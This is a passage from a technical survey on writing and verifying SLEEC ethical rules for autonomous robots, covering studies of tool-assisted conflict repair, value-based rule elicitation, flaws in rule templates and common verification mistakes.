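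| Rule set | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| ALMI | 4 of 4 in 12½ minutes | 2 of 4 when time ran out |
| ASPEN, forest protection | 4 of 4 in 25 minutes | 2 of 4 when time ran out |

The average time per repaired fault fell by 63%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there were only two groups and eight faults, and both groups did the unaided task second, when they may have been tired. Participants also reported syntax errors in the suggestions. More importantly, the study measured whether the conflicts disappeared, and deleting a useful rule can also remove a conflict. A team that accepts a suggested repair should therefore rerun the checks for concerns and purposes as well as the conflict check.

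### Rules derived from stakeholders' values

Stakeholders usually start with a principle such as autonomy and work towards a rule about something the robot can observe. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a process in which experts revise the rules until every conflict is resolved, and concludes that the resulting set is conflict-free. That conclusion depends on the experts noticing every conflict.

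In Feng and colleagues' second experiment, a lawyer and a doctor used a structured elicitation method to write 57 rules for Casper, a robot that helps people with dementia, and checked them by hand. Automated tools later found 22 vacuous conflicts, two situational conflicts and 12 redundancies in those rules. A philosopher and a psychologist who used both the method and the tools wrote 26 rules for the same robot and resolved every fault the tools found, but took at least twice as long. The comparison involves only two pairs of people, all co-authors of the paper, so it can't separate the effect of the tools from differences between the pairs.

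Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, automate more of the path from values to rules. Stakeholders record a value, such as autonomy, and an observable proxy for it, such as consent. They link these to the system's goals and divide the goals into tasks. Software then fills in rule templates for each task, including these three:

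```
when StartTask then PursuingTask within TemporalConstraint
when PursuingTask and PostCond then AchievedTask
  unless not PostCond then ReportFailureTask
when ObstacleEvent then not PursuingTask
```

The case study applied the method to a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. LEGOS-SLEEC found a conflict between the rule to start outdoor monitoring within 300 seconds and the rule to stop it when the patient restricts consent. Stakeholders can use the rule names to trace each rule to the goal behind it, and so see that they are weighing health monitoring against autonomy. This single case study shows that the method can work, but it does not compare the resulting rules with rules that people wrote directly.

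The templates need checking too. In the second one, the exception can never apply under N-Check's semantics, because `PostCond` would have to be both true and false when the rule is triggered, so a failed task creates no duty to report the failure. Removing `and PostCond` from the trigger would fix this. The third template has no time limit, so on the zero-limit reading it stops monitoring only for an instant. The conflict above then arises only if the patient restricts consent exactly when the 300 seconds run out.

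A formula for the consent goal covers each sensor individually, which SLEEC rules cannot do. But as printed, it restricts monitoring only for patients who have given full consent, so the system could use any sensor on a patient who had agreed to only a few. Checking the formula against a shared trace that includes such a patient would reveal the mistake.

### Common errors and how they show

- The team takes a clean pairwise check as proof that the whole rule set is consistent. The error shows when LEGOS-SLEEC analyses the full file, or when FDR finds a deadlock after an engineer composes three or more rule processes.
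- A design passes a rule that it never triggers. To detect this, the engineer checks the design against `G ¬trigger`. If that formula holds, the pass says nothing about the robot's response. For a log, the sign is a trigger count of zero.
- The tick is too coarse for the deadline, so a late response passes. Repeating the check with a shorter tick then gives a different verdict.
- Someone presents a consistent rule set as evidence that the robot complies. The evidence then contains no model or log of the robot. Removing the robot's telephone connection would leave LEGOS-SLEEC's result unchanged, even though the robot could no longer obey R2.
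- A repair removes the conflict along with the protection. The conflict check passes, but a concern that the old rules prevented now produces a trace.
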